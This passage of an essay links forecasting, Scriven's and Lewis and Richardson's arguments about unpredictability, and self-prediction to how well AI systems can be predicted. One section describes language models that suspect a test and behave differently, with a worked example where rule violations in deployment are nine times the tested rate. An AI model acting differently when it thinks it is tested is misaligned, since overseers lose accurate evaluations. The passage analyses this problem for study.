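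The largest of the three networks has too many regions to go through one by one, because their number grows exponentially as the network reads more numbers. The researchers worked out roughly what five of its 16 hidden units compute. One unit, for example, stores the largest number before the most recent one, or zero if all the earlier numbers are negative. They extended this idea to design a network by hand, with 22 hidden units, that gets 99 per cent of lists right, more than the trained one. But most of the other 11 units in the trained network have dense connections that the researchers could not untangle, and the small errors in their descriptions added up. They could not use what they knew to estimate the trained network's accuracy well, and ARC would regard an estimate that matched sampling as a major breakthrough.

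Language models have billions of times more parameters. Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that he can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a simple type of mathematics problem but cannot predict the rate from how the model works. He thinks it very likely that every such regularity has a good explanation, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every surprising pattern they found in simpler computations. He gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the network was. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to record structure as training adds it to the model and pass the record to the estimator. The plan relies on the second claim. Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers'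 work unnecessary.

ARC hopes to predict averages and probabilities. Similarly, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect a theory of how networks learn to predict aggregate statistics in typical cases rather than every detail. They think the obstacle is the complexity of the learning process, since nothing about it is hidden.

### Understanding as a saving

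ARC's work implies that knowledge of a mechanism counts as understanding when it reduces the computation needed to predict behaviour. *Low probability estimation*, the summary of a talk on this research, suggests that the matching sampling principle might serve as a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* calls the principle a welcome, clear goal for the field. Defining understanding this way also sensibly implies that the person with the radio's wiring diagram does not yet understand the radio if they can only trace one signal at a time.

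Under this definition, an "explanation" could contain the network's average output, which would make prediction require no computation but give no understanding. ARC therefore requires the method to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network, so that a few stored answers are not enough. A long list of separate checks could still satisfy the definition when the network is tiny, because running them takes little computation. For full understanding, ARC uses a stricter measure that counts the bits of surprising information in an explanation. Checking the sign of a weight counts as one bit, for example, because a coin toss would get it right half the time. The explanation of the 10-parameter network uses about 40 bits, which is plausibly no more than training needed to select that network. Checking every region of a deep network would take more bits than its weights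 contain.

Even with these repairs, a prediction that takes little compute may leave people without understanding. ARC expects explanations of large networks to be formal objects, perhaps as big and as hard to read as the networks themselves, which only an algorithm could use. By de Regt's criterion, a scientist who relied on such an algorithm would not find the network intelligible. The definition also depends on the word "mechanistic" to rule out methods that exploit a mere correlation, like forecasting storms from a barometer. ARC admits it has no formal definition of that word.

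The definition is too strong if it always requires an improvement over sampling. ARC describes a program that reads 100 bits but ignores all except the first ten, and happens to return 1 for 49 per cent of the 1,024 possible ten-bit inputs. Someone who knows this structure understands everything there is to understand about the program, but still has to run most of the 1,024 cases to get an accurate figure. With time to run only half of them, they would do only slightly better than someone who sampled at random.

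For this reason ARC's principle requires only that mechanistic methods match sampling. After N runs, the squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/N, so its sum over N = 1, 2, 3, … grows without limit. ARC had also conjectured that some mechanistic method could always do slightly better, keeping the corresponding sum finite. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) confirms this for several problems, including estimating the fraction of assignments that solve a random logical puzzle similar to 3-SAT. It also reports a counterexample to the general claim, which an internal OpenAI model found and proved. If understanding a process required even this small advantage over sampling, nobody could understand some processes, however much they knew about them.

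The 432-parameter network suggests a more moderate definition of understanding. ARC's researchers used its method to build a better network, so it would be odd to say they understood nothing about it. They can also make some predictions with little computation, such as roughly what one of the five units will contain after any list of numbers, without running the other units. Whether knowledge of a mechanism saves computation, and whether it counts as understanding, both depend on the question. The researchers understand what those five units do, but not why the network is right 95.3 per cent of the time.

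## Predictions that reach the system they are about

When researchers estimate how often a small network gives the right answer, their estimate does not affect the network, just as Clairaut's forecast did not affect the comet. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, points out that even a prediction of a comet's return might lead people to intercept and destroy it. People, markets and some machines can react to a forecast themselves.

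### A box with two lights

A counterpredictive device can be very simple. Ismael describes a box with a red light and a green light. When somebody enters a prediction of which light will flash, the box flashes the other one. *Free will and the paradox of predictability* (Syrakos, 2024) gives a version in a few lines of code. The program asks the user to predict whether it will print "true" or "false", reads the answer and prints the other word.

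Both devices are deterministic. Anyone who watches another person enter a prediction can tell which light will come on. The difficulty arises only when the person entering the prediction also has to get it right.

Ismael asks what would happen if Laplace's intellect were part of a deterministic world and had to enter its prediction into the box. The past and the laws together fix which light will flash, so an intellect that knew them should be able to work it out. But whichever colour it enters, the box will flash the other one. Ismael argues that no predictor inside the world can know that its list of facts is complete. This cannot fully explain the failure, because the prediction would still be wrong if the predictor's facts happened to be complete and correct.

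### Scriven's proof

Scriven reached a similar problem from the social sciences, where publishing a prediction can make it false. If a poll predicts that a candidate will win an election, some of the candidate's supporters may vote differently as a result. He noticed that a prediction can have this effect without being announced. An insurance agent who refuses to cover a driver shows that he expects an accident, and the driver may then become more careful. A person may also merely suspect that somebody has made a prediction, work out what it must be, and do something else.

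Scriven calls people contrapredictive if surprising the predictor matters more to them than getting the option they like best. If ūᵢ is the value of option i when the predictor has foreseen it, and u is the extra value of a surprise, the condition is

u > max ūᵢ − min ūᵢ.

Suppose a restaurant customer values the best dish at 10, the worst at 7 and surprising the waiter at 4. If the waiter has predicted that the customer will order the best dish, ordering it is worth 10 to the customer, but ordering even the worst dish is worth 11.

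The proof concerns a predictor, P, who tries to infer the choice of a person, C, from a body of information, I. It has three premises:

- C chooses rationally between at least two options and is physically able to take any of them.
- C is contrapredictive towards P.
- C knows that I is the information P has, and can work out everything that I implies about the choice before having to make it.

The argument then runs as follows:

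1. Suppose that I implies that C will choose a particular option, and that this is true.
2. C can derive the same conclusion from I, and therefore knows what P predicts.
3. C would rather falsify the prediction, and therefore chooses another option.
4. The prediction is then false, which contradicts the supposition.

Scriven concludes that I implies either a false prediction about the choice or none at all. If P learns something new about C, P may be able to predict this choice after all, but loses that ability once C has the information too. Scriven compares this with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that certain mathematical systems leave some formula unprovable, however much anyone strengthens them.

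The proof rules out only predictions of the exact choice. If C has a hundred options, P can be fairly confident that C will not take the 37th, though this is not very informative. C also cannot always falsify everyone's prediction at once. If the only options are red and green, and one person predicts red and another green, one of them will be right. In general, the number of different predictions C can falsify at once is at most one less than the number of options.

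Scriven used an experiment on himself to answer the objection that if P really knew everything about C, C would have to do as predicted. Someone announces a guess about whether he will turn his head left or right, and he turns the other way. An all-knowing psychologist would also have had to say left or right, so there is an even chance that the guess matched the psychologist's prediction. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is 1 in 1,024. The experiment shows that he can defy any prediction he hears, including a well-informed one, which is a modest ability because the box has it too.

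Scriven thought that if determinism is true, C's choice has a cause, which people may be able to discover later. "This capacity for explanation is what I take determinism to mean", he writes, and he adds that if determinism meant predictability in principle, his proof would refute it. He had taken the same view of paresis, which doctors can explain but could not have predicted. Determinism in the usual sense, however, is about what the laws fix, whether or not anybody ever explains it.

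That sense also reveals a fault in the proof. Suppose the world is deterministic and I describes the whole of it, including P and C. Then I does imply what C will choose, because the laws and the total state leave only one possibility. The contradiction must come from somewhere else, most likely from the assumption that P and C can both finish their calculations.

### Two calculations that depend on each other

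In 1966, Lewis and Richardson argued in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* that the proof depends on a premise Scriven had not noticed. They call C the avoider. If the predictor fails only for lack of computing power, a better predictor might succeed. So the proof needs both a predictor who can do enough calculation to finish and an avoider who can do enough to copy the prediction and act against it. But the more the avoider calculates, the more the predictor has to work through, and vice versa.

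Lewis and Richardson call the missing assumption the Compatibility Premise. It states that some pair of amounts of calculation would let the predictor and the avoider both finish against each other. They illustrate it with two graphs, with the avoider's calculation on the horizontal axis and the predictor's on the vertical. Each graph marks the region where the predictor finishes and the region where the avoider finishes. In the graph for a true premise, the regions overlap in the upper right corner, where both sides have plenty of computing power. In the graph for a false premise, the regions do not overlap, so at every point at least one side runs out of computing power before it finishes.

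A simple case shows how the premise can be false. Suppose the predictor has to follow every step the avoider takes and then take one more to state the result. If the predictor can take p steps and the avoider can take a, the predictor finishes only if p > a. If the avoider has to follow the predictor in the same way, it finishes only if a > p. No two numbers satisfy both conditions. Lewis and Richardson mention a parallel in studies of arms races. If two countries each feel safe only when they have more weapons than the other, no pair of arsenals will make both feel safe.

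If the predictor finishes and the avoider does not, the prediction succeeds because the avoider never learns what to defy. A predictor that does not finish can only guess. Anticipating the avoider and reversing the prediction does not help, because an avoider with enough computing power reproduces the predictor's final answer and defies it.

Lewis and Richardson think the premise is easy to overlook because the claim that both sides can in principle calculate enough is ambiguous. For any avoider, there could be a predictor with enough computing power, and for any predictor, there could be an avoider with enough. It does not follow that both could have enough against each other. Similarly, every whole number has a larger one, but no two numbers are each larger than the other.

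Scriven could give the avoider unlimited time, so that it can postpone its choice until it has either copied the prediction or found that the predictor cannot finish. Lewis and Richardson reply that the predictor could then have unlimited time as well. Unless the Compatibility Premise is true, both would calculate forever, and Lewis and Richardson do not accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

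They say they can find no reason to accept the premise and that its strange consequence is a good reason to reject it, though they do not prove it false in every case. This is enough to undermine Scriven's claim that some person could be unpredictable to every possible predictor. They accept the weaker claim that for every predictor there could be an avoider whom that predictor cannot predict.

Under the weaker claim, it matters whether a neural network or its predictor has more computing power. The developers of a language model can run a complete copy of it with computing power to spare. The model does a limited amount of calculation for each token and cannot run a copy of its developers. On a single known input, the developers can therefore finish their prediction, but the model cannot finish the calculation it would need to avoid it.

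### When the predictor has to announce its answer

Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* describes a box with two lights, based on an example by the philosopher Richard Holton. A superintelligent predictor has to say whether a blue or a red bulb will light at noon. It records its prediction at 11:59 by pressing a blue or a red button, and a small circuit then lights the bulb of the other colour. The circuit doesn't have to copy the predictor's calculation, because the button press gives it the result.

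The predictor can have any amount of time and computing power before 11:59. The circuit then has a minute to perform one simple operation. The predictor and the circuit always finish, so forced disclosure revives the puzzle without the Compatibility Premise. Ismael says the causal order is what matters here, because the prediction comes before the circuit's reaction however fast the predictor is.

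Let b be 1 if the predictor presses the blue button and 0 if it presses the red one, and let L be 1 if the blue bulb lights and 0 if the red one does. The wiring makes L = 1 − b. The prediction is correct only if L = b, so a correct prediction would require

b = 1 − b,

and neither 0 nor 1 satisfies this equation. More facts about the circuit would not help, because the predictor already knows exactly how it works.

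The predictor may even know which bulb will light. Suppose it has a rule to press blue whenever it finds that neither button gives a correct prediction. At 11:58 it can work out that it will press blue and that the red bulb will therefore light. It can store this correct prediction in its memory. *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens, 2022) describes such a predictor as stuck with its correct prediction, because revealing the prediction would make it false. The predictor still fails at its task if it chooses a button at random or refuses to press either.

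### Four diagnoses

Philosophers disagree about what the puzzle reveals. Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers explained it in 2010 by distinguishing embedded predictors from external ones. According to Takács, they think the paradox arises only when the predictor is part of the world, the prediction reaches the system, and the system acts against it. An observer outside the world, whose forecast is not an event in it, can calculate which button the embedded predictor will press and conclude that the other bulb will light.

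This explains why determinism can be true even though the embedded predictor fails. But a predictor inside the world can also be right, such as a person in the next room who works out the result and keeps quiet. Rummens now says that the physical nature of a prediction does not by itself create the paradox. He also finds it unclear what powers an external predictor would have, and thinks this is probably a good reason to drop the idea of external prediction.

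Ismael emphasises instead that the prediction is one of the causes of the event. The earlier facts affect the light only through the button, so a predictor that leaves out its own prediction omits part of what determines the result. If it includes the prediction, it has to predict what it will predict, and every new answer changes what it has to take into account. This diagnosis correctly distinguishes the person who presses the button from the silent person in the next room. It also allows for predictions that affect their subject to different degrees. A tide forecast has practically no effect on the sea, while a published election forecast may affect who votes, and investors constantly trade on one another's predictions.

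Victor Gijsbers traces the paradox to Turing's proof about the halting problem, in which a program does the opposite of what a supposed halting checker predicts. According to Takács, Gijsbers argues that it does not matter whether the predictor is inside or outside the world. If a system can run the same procedure that a predictor uses, it can act contrary to the prediction, and the procedure will fail for that system wherever the predictor is.

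Rummens accepts that Gijsbers's example is valid but denies that all versions of the paradox work this way. The button case is fully decidable, since anyone who knows the predictor's rule can work out which bulb will light. Syrakos objects that the halting problem concerns whether a program will ever do something, whereas the bulb lights at a known time. Both objections are correct for the button case. The comparison with the halting problem fits Scriven's avoider much better, because the avoider copies the predictor's calculation. If predictor and avoider each simulate the other without a time limit, neither finishes, just as a checker never returns an answer if it simulates a program that simulates the checker.

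Takács agrees with Gijsbers and concludes that nobody can predict any deterministic system. This conclusion is much too strong, since Turing's theorem is compatible with perfect predictions about many programs.

Other critics think the puzzle shows nothing about determinism. Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, see no need to deny that Laplace's intellect could exist inside the world. They compare the puzzle to saying, in effect, "I correctly predict that you will have eggs tomorrow, and because you hear this you will not have eggs." This is incoherent whether or not the world is deterministic. They add that the same puzzle would arise for a being that received information from the future without calculating anything.

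Syrakos makes a similar point with a row of dominoes, each of which knocks over the next when someone pushes the first. A heavy block beyond the last domino holds it up if placed in the nearer of two slots, and lets it fall if placed in the farther one. Anyone who sees where the block is can predict the result. Suppose, though, that the predictor must announce "it will fall" by putting the block in the nearer slot, and "it will stand" by putting it in the farther one. Described without the word "prediction", the task is to make the domino fall while the block holds it up, or stand while nothing supports it, which is impossible because the dominoes behave so reliably.

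Dorst agrees that the encounter between the intellect and the box is logically impossible but still wants an explanation, just as mathematicians prefer a proof that shows why a theorem is true. He imagines a stone tablet on which God has listed everything that will ever happen. Someone reads there which colour the box will flash and enters it, but the box flashes the other colour. Dorst finds it mysterious that even the most careful reader must have misread the tablet. He proposes that laws of nature are summaries of everything that happens, including the failed prediction, so nobody could have known the true laws beforehand and used them to make that prediction.

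A less ambitious explanation, which requires no special theory of laws, seems to be enough. A complete list of events has to include what the reader enters into the box. If the reader always enters the colour the tablet gives for the light, the wiring of the box ensures that no tablet naming a colour can be accurate.

The critics are right that the box is no evidence against determinism, but the impossibility they describe still limits what a forecaster can do with full knowledge of the mechanism. A forecaster who has to publish may have no correct forecast to give, depending on how the system reacts to publication.

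### Public forecasts that come true

Many systems react to a forecast without doing the exact opposite of what it predicts. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani argued in *The Predictability of Social Events* that a forecaster can sometimes allow for the public's reaction and still publish a correct forecast. The economist Herbert Simon argued the same in a separate article that year.

Suppose a traffic service publishes a forecast p of the share of drivers who will take a bridge tomorrow rather than a tunnel. The more crowded people expect the bridge to be, the more of them choose the tunnel. Let the share who actually take the bridge be

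r(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p.

If the service forecasts 0.9, only 0.45 of the drivers take the bridge. If it forecasts 0.45, the share is 0.675. A correct forecast is a fixed point, which is a value of p that produces itself:

p = 0.9 − 0.5p, so 1.5p = 0.9 and p = 0.6.

If the service publishes 0.6, the share is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so the forecast is correct even though the drivers have read it and reacted to it.

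For a single share, a fixed point exists whenever the reaction is continuous, meaning that small changes in the forecast never make the result jump. The result cannot be less than 0 when the forecast is 0, or more than 1 when the forecast is 1. On a graph, the curve of r(p) therefore starts on or above the diagonal line where forecast and result are equal, and ends on or below it. Since the curve has no jumps, it must meet the line somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to forecasts of several quantities at once.

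The service could also find the correct forecast by publishing each day's result as the next day's forecast. The forecasts would be 0.9, 0.45, 0.675, 0.5625 and so on, each with half the error of the one before. This method does not always work. If the reaction were r(p) = 1 − p, a forecast of 0.8 would produce 0.2, and a forecast of 0.2 would produce 0.8. The service would alternate between the two forever, although a forecast of 0.5 would have been correct.

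The box with two lights follows the same formula, r(p) = 1 − p, if 1 stands for green and 0 for red. The only difference is that the forecast must be either 0 or 1. This rules out the fixed point, 0.5, and both allowed forecasts are wrong.

Letting the forecaster announce a probability may not solve the problem. Somebody could build a box that flashes red if the announced probability of green is at least 50 per cent, and green otherwise. The box would flash red every time the forecast for green was 80 per cent, and green every time it was 20 per cent. Scriven similarly argues that people can falsify predictions about how often they will do something as easily as predictions of a single choice.

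He also thinks elections can have a jump of this kind. Suppose a candidate would get 52 per cent of the vote without a published forecast, but some of the candidate's supporters will switch sides if a forecast shows the candidate winning. If these voters make up 5 per cent of the electorate, the candidate loses with 47 per cent after a forecast of victory and wins with 52 per cent after any other forecast, so no published forecast can name the right winner. If these voters make up only 1 per cent, the candidate gets 51 per cent after a forecast of victory, and a pollster who publishes 51 per cent will be right.

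Some reactions have more than one fixed point. If all of a bank's customers withdraw their money when they read that most others will, and none do when they read that hardly anyone will, then the forecasts "everyone will withdraw" and "nobody will withdraw" would each come true if published. Someone who knew exactly how every customer would react could not derive the outcome from that knowledge alone, because it also depends on which forecast the forecaster chooses to publish.

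Even when voters react continuously to a forecast, the forecaster has to know how they react. Scriven points out that Simon's pollster succeeds by knowing how people would have voted without a forecast and how a forecast changes their votes, neither of which the voters know. A rich voter who paid for a private poll could learn both and make an exact forecast wrong by voting differently. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modelled a whole market under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy.

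### Models that learn of forecasts or suspect a test

A language model can receive a forecast about itself in its prompt. Suppose researchers ask a model a question that it answers with the single token "yes" or "no", and tell it beforehand the percentage chance that it will say "yes". The model's probability of saying "yes" may not change smoothly with the forecast, because the model receives the number as text, and "49" and "50" are different strings that may have quite different effects. But researchers who have the weights can look for a correct forecast without assuming smoothness. They can run the model with each whole percentage from 0 to 100 in the prompt, compute the probability of "yes" each time, and check whether any forecast is close to the probability it produces. If the model behaves like the box with the 50 per cent threshold, none will be.

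The researchers can still make a correct prediction if they keep it secret. They run a copy of the model on the exact prompt it will receive, with the same random numbers and the same order of operations, and record the output. The model will then produce that output, even if it has been trained to defy every prediction. Any guess it makes about the prediction is computed from the prompt, and the copy computes the same guess from the same prompt. Scriven says that secret predictions are still predictions. His proof applies to an avoider who can reconstruct the prediction, and this model cannot do so because the researchers calculate more than it does.

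Developers seldom know in advance exactly which prompts a model will receive in use, so they test it on prompts they have written themselves and assume that it will behave similarly. This assumption can fail if the model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. Some recent models write during a task that it may be a test, which makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

The effect could be large. Suppose a model never breaks a rule when it suspects a test, but breaks it in 2 per cent of cases when it does not. If the model is suspicious in 90 per cent of tests, testers will find violations in 0.2 per cent of cases. If it is suspicious in only 10 per cent of real tasks, the rate in use will be 1.8 per cent, nine times as high. The testers have counted correctly, but the model is suspicious far more often in their sample than in use.

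Such a model is not a counterpredictive device, because it need not know what anybody has predicted and may have no tendency to prove predictions wrong. A forecast that it will follow the rule in tests would be correct even if the model read it. The problem arises because the test inputs contain clues that real tasks lack. Making tests more like real tasks might therefore reduce the problem, whereas no additional knowledge would help a predictor predict the box with two lights. How often a model mentions being tested is only a rough guide to the size of the problem, because a model may mention the possibility without changing its behaviour, or react to signs of a test without mentioning them.

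A forecast can also stop being secret once the predictor acts on it. The driver learned the insurance agent's forecast from the refusal. Scriven advises that, in a limited war, someone with secret information that predicts an opponent's moves should save it for an occasion when the gain is very large, because acting on it may reveal it. Developers face the same difficulty if they remove a password from an agent's files because they expect the agent to misuse it. The agent may notice that the password is missing, and its next action will then depend partly on the forecast.

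## Deciding and predicting one's own action

Researchers can keep a forecast secret from the model it is about, and Scriven's avoider has to work out what somebody else has predicted. But a person who predicts their own choice already knows the prediction and may still be able to do something else. Some philosophers conclude that people can never fully predict their own decisions, however much they know about their own brains. Others think that people predict their own decisions all the time.

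### A calculation that has to cover itself

In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that no machine can completely predict its own future, even if it obeys deterministic laws. The machine is part of what it has to predict, so its calculation has to cover the calculation itself. Suppose it works through its own steps one at a time. If the whole run takes T steps, the machine has to reproduce all T of them and then take at least one more to state the result, so

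T ≥ T + 1.

No number satisfies this, and the machine never finishes.

Popper also used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that a machine cannot predict its own answers to certain mathematical questions. In a 1957 preface, quoted in the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he wrote that no scientific predictor can "possibly predict, by scientific methods, its own future results". He used this to argue against theories meant to predict the course of history, because history depends partly on what people will discover.

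These arguments rule out less than Popper thought. If the machine were designed to refuse the troublesome mathematical questions, it could predict the refusal. A program can also contain its own complete code, and it need not simulate itself to predict its output. For example, a program that prints "7" for every input can correctly state in advance that it will print "7". A machine never finishes predicting itself when it has no shortcut and has to follow every step.

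The physicist Seth Lloyd similarly argued that people cannot in general find out what they will decide with less work than it takes to decide. Ismael thinks this is irrelevant, because someone with a quicker method could see its prediction and then decide the opposite.

The British brain scientist Donald MacKay thought that a prediction of a person's decision could be complete without that person being bound to accept it. MacKay (1960), in *Man as a Mechanism*, imagines a "super-scientist" who can see everything in someone's brain and calculate what will happen next. If the scientist describes the part that controls metabolism, the person can read the description and believe it without making it wrong. Reading about one's own breathing may change its rate, but the scientist can allow for that in advance. MacKay thinks the scientist cannot do the same for the part of the brain that will store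 the belief in the description. That part is blank before the person reads the description, and believing the description changes it.

MacKay concludes that the description may be valid for a scientist who keeps quiet, although the person would be wrong to believe it. He adds that it is therefore not "the truth", because anyone would be right to believe the truth. This last step is a mistake. The sentence "it is raining and I don't believe that it is raining" may well be true, and other people can believe the same thing about the speaker, but the speaker cannot rationally believe it. Hájek calls such cases blindspots in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, taking the term from the philosopher Roy Sorensen. MacKay's description is a blindspot for one person, but that does not make it less true.

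The scientist could also look for a fixed point, as the traffic service did. This is a description that correctly gives the state the brain will be in if the person believes it. MacKay later answered that the person would not be obliged to believe even this description. It would be correct only if the person believed it, so someone who rejected it would not be making a mistake.

Takács imagines Peter reading a forecast of his own decision on a monitor. The forecast follows from the laws and the present state of his brain, but reading it changes that state. Takács therefore draws the stronger conclusion that Peter can never predict what he will decide. But many different brain states can lead to the same decision. If Peter wants coffee and reads that he will order coffee, he will probably order it.

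### Being certain and still having to decide

In *Decision, Intention and Certainty* (1958), Stuart Hampshire and H. L. A. Hart distinguished two sources of certainty about one's own actions. A man may be certain that he will leave a party at ten because he has decided to, or because he has noticed that he always gets tired by then. They held that in the second case he is treating his departure as something that will happen to him and is no longer deciding whether to leave.

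Carl Ginet argued in *Can the Will Be Caused?* (1962) that nobody can know their own decision before making it. On his account, deciding means moving from uncertainty about what one will do to a kind of certainty, by making up one's mind. Somebody who already knew what they would decide could not make this move. Ginet concluded that decisions have no causes, because if they did, a person could learn the causes and predict their own decision from them.

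Hieronymi (2026) agrees in *Prediction and Decision* that predicting differs from deciding. A tennis player who asks whether she will lose looks for evidence, such as her opponent's recent results. If she asks whether to lose on purpose, she looks for reasons in favour of losing. Hieronymi also imagines neuroscientists who have put a chip in a volunteer's brain and announce that he will go for a walk at lunchtime. He believes them, but the belief does not make him walk, and to walk intentionally he still has to decide to.

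However, Hieronymi denies that certainty prevents a decision. Suppose a woman is certain that she will adopt a child because her best friend, whom she trusts completely, has told her so. She has not decided to adopt, because she does not yet see the reasons as her friend expects her to. She can come to see them that way, and so decide, without forgetting or doubting the forecast.

According to Hieronymi, deciding is pointless when a person believes it will make no difference. A patient with a genetic condition may have a 30 per cent chance of a fatal illness whatever he does. The outcome is uncertain, yet he has nothing to decide. The adoption, by contrast, is certain but depends on the woman's decision.

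This is a good reply to Ginet because it explains what the agent still has to do after she is certain. Ginet could answer that she is merely confident and does not know. But she may have as good evidence as anyone ever has about another person's future. If that is not enough for knowledge, her friend does not know either, and the argument is no longer specific to predicting oneself.

### Betting on one's own choice

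Isaac Levi defended the stricter view that people should not even assign probabilities to the options they are choosing between. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) relies on a common measure of belief, in which a person's probability for an event is the highest price they would pay for a bet that pays 1 if the event happens.

Suppose a diner values red wine at 5 and white wine at 3. Before she chooses, somebody offers her a bet at price p that pays 1 if she chooses red. She now has four options:

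| | Buy the bet | Refuse the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Choose red | 6 − p | 5 |
| Choose white | 3 − p | 3 |

At any price below 1, her best option is to buy the bet and choose red. Her highest price is therefore 1, so by this measure she is certain that she will choose red. Levi holds that people deliberating must regard each option as something they might do. If the diner is certain that she won't choose white, she has only one option left, and the principles of rational choice have nothing to rule out. Levi avoids this result by giving up probabilities for one's own choices. He accepts that a person could have them without contradiction, but thinks they would be useless for deciding.

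Wlodek Rabinowicz had criticised this argument in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (2002). He objected that the diner's willingness to buy the bet together with the red wine does not show what she would pay for the bet alone. Levi replied that she controls the wine as well as the bet, so while she is deliberating there is no such thing as the bet alone. But if she can make the bet pay out whenever she likes, the price shows how much control she has and is a poor measure of what she expected to choose.

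Hájek also rejects several other steps in Levi's argument. He argues that rational people need not be certain that they will choose rationally. Even if they are, they may still have to work out which choice is rational. And the diner can be certain that she won't choose white even though she is able to.

Hájek also gives examples in which people seem to have such probabilities. Someone is slowly choosing between jobs at two universities when one of them raises its offer by $10,000. It is natural for this person to think they are now more likely to take that job, although they are still deliberating. Levi's rule would also affect beliefs about other things. Suppose Hájek is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and is sure that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If the rule bars him from having a probability for going to Iraq, it also bars him from having one for her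 worrying.

Katia Vavova, in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), thinks that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the view and a deep puzzle behind it about what people should do with evidence of their own likely choices. Professor Procrastinate, a stock character in this debate, has good reason to write a book review but knows that if he agrees to, he will probably never finish. If he therefore declines, he seems to be using his bad habit as an excuse. If he ignores the evidence and accepts, the editor may never get a review. *Self-Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes this as a tension between treating a choice as one's own to make and managing one's known weaknesses responsibly. The puzzle arises only if the professor can predict his own choice while he is deliberating, which supports Hájek on that point.

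### Answers that make themselves true

J. David Velleman's theory of intention explains why evidence cannot settle a decision for the person making it. Holton summarises the theory in *Free Will XV* as the view that to intend to go for a walk is to believe that one will go as a result of having this belief. Someone choosing between a walk and an evening at home has what Velleman calls epistemic freedom. They can affirm either "I will go out" or "I will stay in", and whichever they affirm will turn out to be correct, even though the two statements contradict each other.

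Ismael illustrates the idea with a machine that displays its answers on a screen. If somebody asks the machine what answer it is about to display, whatever it displays will be correct, so it can pick the answer whose effects it prefers. Ismael thinks a decision is like this, since whatever people decide, it is true that they have decided it. They may still fail to do it. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* points out that the two theories differ here, because Velleman treats a decision as a belief about an action, while Ismael treats it as a belief about the decision itself.

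Ismael's version deals better with weak will. Suppose a man who decides to get up at six does so on 7 mornings out of 10. Evidence does not determine whether he decides to get up at six tomorrow. Once he has decided, though, he should estimate a 70 per cent chance that he will do it, as anyone else would.

Epistemic freedom is a modest kind of freedom, because the evidence can leave open what a system will do even when the causes allow only one outcome. For example, a program that prints a single letter can correctly "predict" its own output by printing it, even if its code allows only the letter A.

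Elizabeth Anscombe gave a reason to think that an intention is not a prediction. In *Intention* (1957) she argued that people normally know what they are doing without observing themselves, and called this practical knowledge. In her best-known example, a man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The list and the detective's record might contain the same words. But if the list has butter on it and the man comes home with margarine, the mistake is in what he bought, and he cannot put it right by changing "butter" to "margarine" on the list. If the detective has written "butter", the mistake is in his record, and he should correct it.

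A shopper who knew everything about herself could write both a shopping list and an accurate forecast of what she will buy. If she always forgets the butter, the list would include it but the forecast would not. When she comes home without butter, her forecast is right, but she has still made a mistake, because she meant to buy it. Even a perfect forecast would therefore not replace the list, which records what she means to buy.

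### What an outside observer can know

A silent observer could still predict the decision. MacKay says that the scientist's description is valid for someone who keeps it quiet, and the friend in Hieronymi's example predicts the adoption correctly. Ginet's conclusion that decisions have no causes therefore does not follow. At most, the person deciding cannot use knowledge of the causes to learn the decision in advance, though someone else may be able to.

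In a blog post, *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), Amanda Askell considers the stronger claim that if an agent is free to choose, her action cannot always be predicted, even by someone who has full information about her and her situation, and even if she does not use chance to decide. If the claim covers every predictor, it is false for a deterministic agent, since a powerful enough observer could predict her in secret. Like Scriven's claim, it is more plausible for predictions that she can learn or work out for herself.

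Christian List defends another kind of openness in *Free Will, Determinism, and the Possibility of Doing Otherwise* (2014), arguing that a person can have more than one option even if physics is deterministic. He distinguishes the physical state of the world from an agent's psychological state, which is described in terms such as beliefs and desires. Many physical states can correspond to the same psychological state. Each of them may fix exactly one future, but those futures can differ, so the psychological state leaves several actions possible.

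The rule that doubles a number and drops the whole part works the same way. Call a number low if it is below 0.5 and high otherwise. Both 0.2 and 0.3 are low, but the rule turns 0.2 into 0.4, which is low, and 0.3 into 0.6, which is high. Although the rule is deterministic, knowing only that a number is low does not determine whether the next one will be low or high.

List denies that this openness is only ignorance. Anyone who knows whether the actual number is 0.2 or 0.3 can say what follows, but List replies that he is describing what psychological states leave possible, which does not depend on what anybody knows. He is right, since learning the number does not change what follows from its being low. But the outcome of a coin toss is open in the same sense if one describes only which side is up at the start, and a coin has no options. List therefore needs a further argument that the psychological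 description is the right one for deciding what a person can do. Whether or not he has one, this openness limits only predictors who rely on the psychological description. Someone who knows the full physical state can work out the action and then describe it in psychological terms.

### Whether language models can predict themselves

In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether a language model can predict its own behaviour better than outsiders can. They asked models about hypothetical cases, such as whether a certain prompt would lead them to favour a short-term or a long-term option. They did not ask a model which word it was about to write, because whatever word it gave would be correct. They fine-tuned one model to predict its own behaviour and trained a second to predict the first from records of what it did. The first model was more accurate than the second, though only on fairly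 simple tasks. The researchers concluded that it was using information about itself that the records did not contain.

A year later, Song and colleagues offered a different explanation. They found that models are generally better at predicting models that resemble them, and that a model predicts itself no better than this pattern implies. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others and attributes this to their access to the concepts they have learned, but does not treat the results as evidence that models monitor their own processing.

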